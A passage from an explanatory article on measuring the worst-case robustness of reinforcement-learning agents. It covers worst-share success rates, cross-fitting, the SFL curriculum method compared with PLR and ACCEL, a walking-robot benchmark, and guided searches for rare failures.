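3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Let the agent play these levels again, and report its average success rate in the new episodes only.

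Without the second run, bad luck would look like weakness. Consider an agent with a 98.29% chance of success on every level, like one of the two agents compared earlier. In ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, it should get about these results:

| Failures in ten attempts | Expected number of levels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,416 |
| 1 | 1,464 |
| 2 | 115 |
| 3 or more | 5 |

The worst 1% would consist of the 5 levels with at least three failures and 95 of those with two. The agent would solve these 100 levels about 80% of the time, although they are no harder for it than any others. In the second run, it would solve them about 98.29% of the time. An agent that always fails on the same 1.71% of levels would score zero on its worst 1% in both runs.

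The second run tends to give too high a rate. Some levels were selected only because the agent was unlucky on them in the first run, and they take the place of harder levels on which it was lucky. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance on 100 of the 10,000 levels and a 98% chance on the rest. The true worst-share rate at 1% is 80%. The first run would give about 74%. The second would give about 90%, because only about 42 of the 100 selected levels would be hard ones. More attempts per level in the first run would reduce both errors.

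Rutherford and colleagues used the test to compare methods that decide which levels an agent trains on. Their own method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), periodically lets the agent try thousands of random levels. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, the method gives the level the score

*p* · (1 − *p*)

SFL trains the agent on the levels it scores highest, which are those the agent solves about half the time. The researchers compared SFL with domain randomisation and two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL.

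In JaxNav, a simulated robot finds its way around obstacles using distance readings from a laser sensor. All the methods solved the vast majority of the full set of levels and scored similarly, with SFL slightly ahead. SFL had a clear lead on the worst levels, for a wide range of shares counted as worst. In Minigrid, a maze game in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it, most methods did about equally well on human-designed mazes, but SFL did significantly better on the worst generated ones. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals vary from task to task, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation both on the worst tasks and in average return.

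The same method therefore came first in these games on both the average and the worst-share rate, but the worst-share rate showed large differences between methods that were barely visible in the average. The order changed somewhat on easier Minigrid mazes with at most half the usual number of walls. All the methods performed about the same there, and versions of PLR and ACCEL that trained only on stored levels were slightly ahead on the smallest shares.

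The regret-based methods did worse because their estimates of regret followed the agent's success rate instead of its room for improvement. As a result, they stored many levels the agent had already mastered. Agents succeeded in an average of 84% to 97% of attempts at the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL, compared with 59% at those selected by SFL. When Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable levels and ranked them by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret in this game, the agents did as well as those trained with SFL. ACCEL also did better with exact regret in the earlier maze experiments.

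### Fourteen training methods on five walking robots

SFL's success came from a test designed by the same researchers, in games where success and failure are clearly distinct. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared SFL with thirteen other ways of choosing training levels, using five simulated four-legged robots. They trained five agents for each combination of method and robot, 350 in all. A level is a piece of terrain described by eight numbers, such as slope, stair height and gap width. The robot succeeds if it covers a set distance without falling.

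The benchmark measures robustness by the success rate on the worst 25% of levels, using a version of the second run called cross-fitting. The agent plays every level in two separate rounds of four episodes. The test program selects the worst levels using one round and scores them using the other, then swaps the rounds and repeats. This precaution is essential with only four episodes per round. According to Gilewicz and colleagues, an agent with a true success rate of 50% on each of 2,000 levels would appear to score 19% on its worst quarter if the same round were used for both selection and scoring. Ranking levels on only four episodes also leaves many ordinary levels in the selection, so the cross-fitted score is likely to be too high when levels differ in difficulty.

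The main finding is that no method's average success rate was among the best on every robot and every set of levels. The table shows five of the methods on two of the robots. The random levels are at a quarter of full difficulty, and the new terrain consists of structured courses, such as staircases and trenches, that no method trained on.

| Training levels | Go1, random levels | Go1, new terrain | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, new terrain |
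|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after each success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| SFL's score with PLR's store of levels | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The method in the third row, which is standard practice for walking robots, makes the terrain harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it makes little progress. This method was among the best in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and level set, more than any other method. Training on random levels from the full range was never among the best.

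On three of the five robots, the method that solved the largest share of random levels was not the best on new terrain. On Barkour, agents trained with SFL's score solved about half as many random levels as agents trained only on easy levels, but far more of the new courses.

The random levels, which Gilewicz and colleagues call "in-distribution", are closer to the training levels of some methods than others. At a quarter of full difficulty, each of the eight numbers stays within a quarter of its full range, around or next to its value on flat ground. A generator that uses the full range would produce such a level about once in 65,536 (4<sup>8</sup>) attempts. These levels are therefore close to a shifted test for agents trained on the full range, which may partly explain why methods with easy training levels did so well on them.

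At full difficulty, no method averaged a success rate above 5% on three of the robots. The success rate on the worst quarter of levels cannot exceed the average, so it could hardly distinguish between the methods on those robots. This kind of measure is most useful for agents that already solve most levels.

### Unrealistic, impossible and rare levels

A search may find levels that nobody would ever encounter. This objection is strongest when the search can build any layout, because the agent may then fail on a level far outside its training. Uesato and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing every track and pose from the usual distribution, and Rutherford and colleagues do the same with their levels. Failures in these tests are realistic in the sense that they occur on levels the generator can produce.

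Agents can also fail outside the usual distribution in physically realistic situations. An article on AIhub describes agents that play well against many ordinary opponents but extremely poorly against opponents trained to exploit them. These opponents can make only legal moves, whereas earlier attacks mostly relied on physically unrealistic changes to the image. The article adds that such opponents would be difficult to find by hand.

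A search for the lowest score may also find impossible levels, which Rutherford and colleagues describe as a common result of methods that train agents on the worst case. In a maze, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists. A game with jumps and moving enemies is harder to check, because a path on the map may be too difficult for any player to follow. If 1% of the levels in a Procgen game were impossible, the upper end of its designers' estimate, every agent would have a worst-share rate of zero at 1%. The tester would have to remove these levels first or use regret instead.

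Whether a rare failure matters depends on how much harm it does and who picks the levels. If the generator picks levels at random and a failure does little harm, failing on one level in a million has almost no effect, and the average already gives it the right weight. A rare failure matters more when it does great harm. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a company for which one car accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, a crash rate above one in 100 million miles is too high, however good the average looks. Rarity is also little protection if someone who wants the agent to fail can choose the level, or if a change in the game makes that kind of level common.

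### When a search finds nothing

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate does not apply when a search finds no failures, because the levels it tests are not a random sample. The agent may have no failures, or the search may have missed them. The humanoid agent that passed every pose from its earlier failures shows how misleading such a result can be.

Uesato and colleagues reply that random testing on a practical budget often finds no failures either, so a guided search is still an improvement. They also estimate the failure rate by weighting the failures, but this has a similar weakness. If the predictor assigns a very low risk to conditions in which the agent often fails, the guided test will seldom include them, and the estimate will usually be too low. Training the predictor on weaker agents helps because the predictor then tends to overestimate the risk. For the humanoid, they also use a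 predictor that raises its risk estimate for poses unlike those in its training data.

As a further safeguard, they suggest running a random test alongside the guided one. The tester uses the random test's estimate if that test finds several failures, and the guided test's estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

Such safeguards do not help with levels that the search cannot reach. For example, a search of CoinRun's default levels could never reveal that an agent ignores the coin, so the tester has to let the search move the coin.
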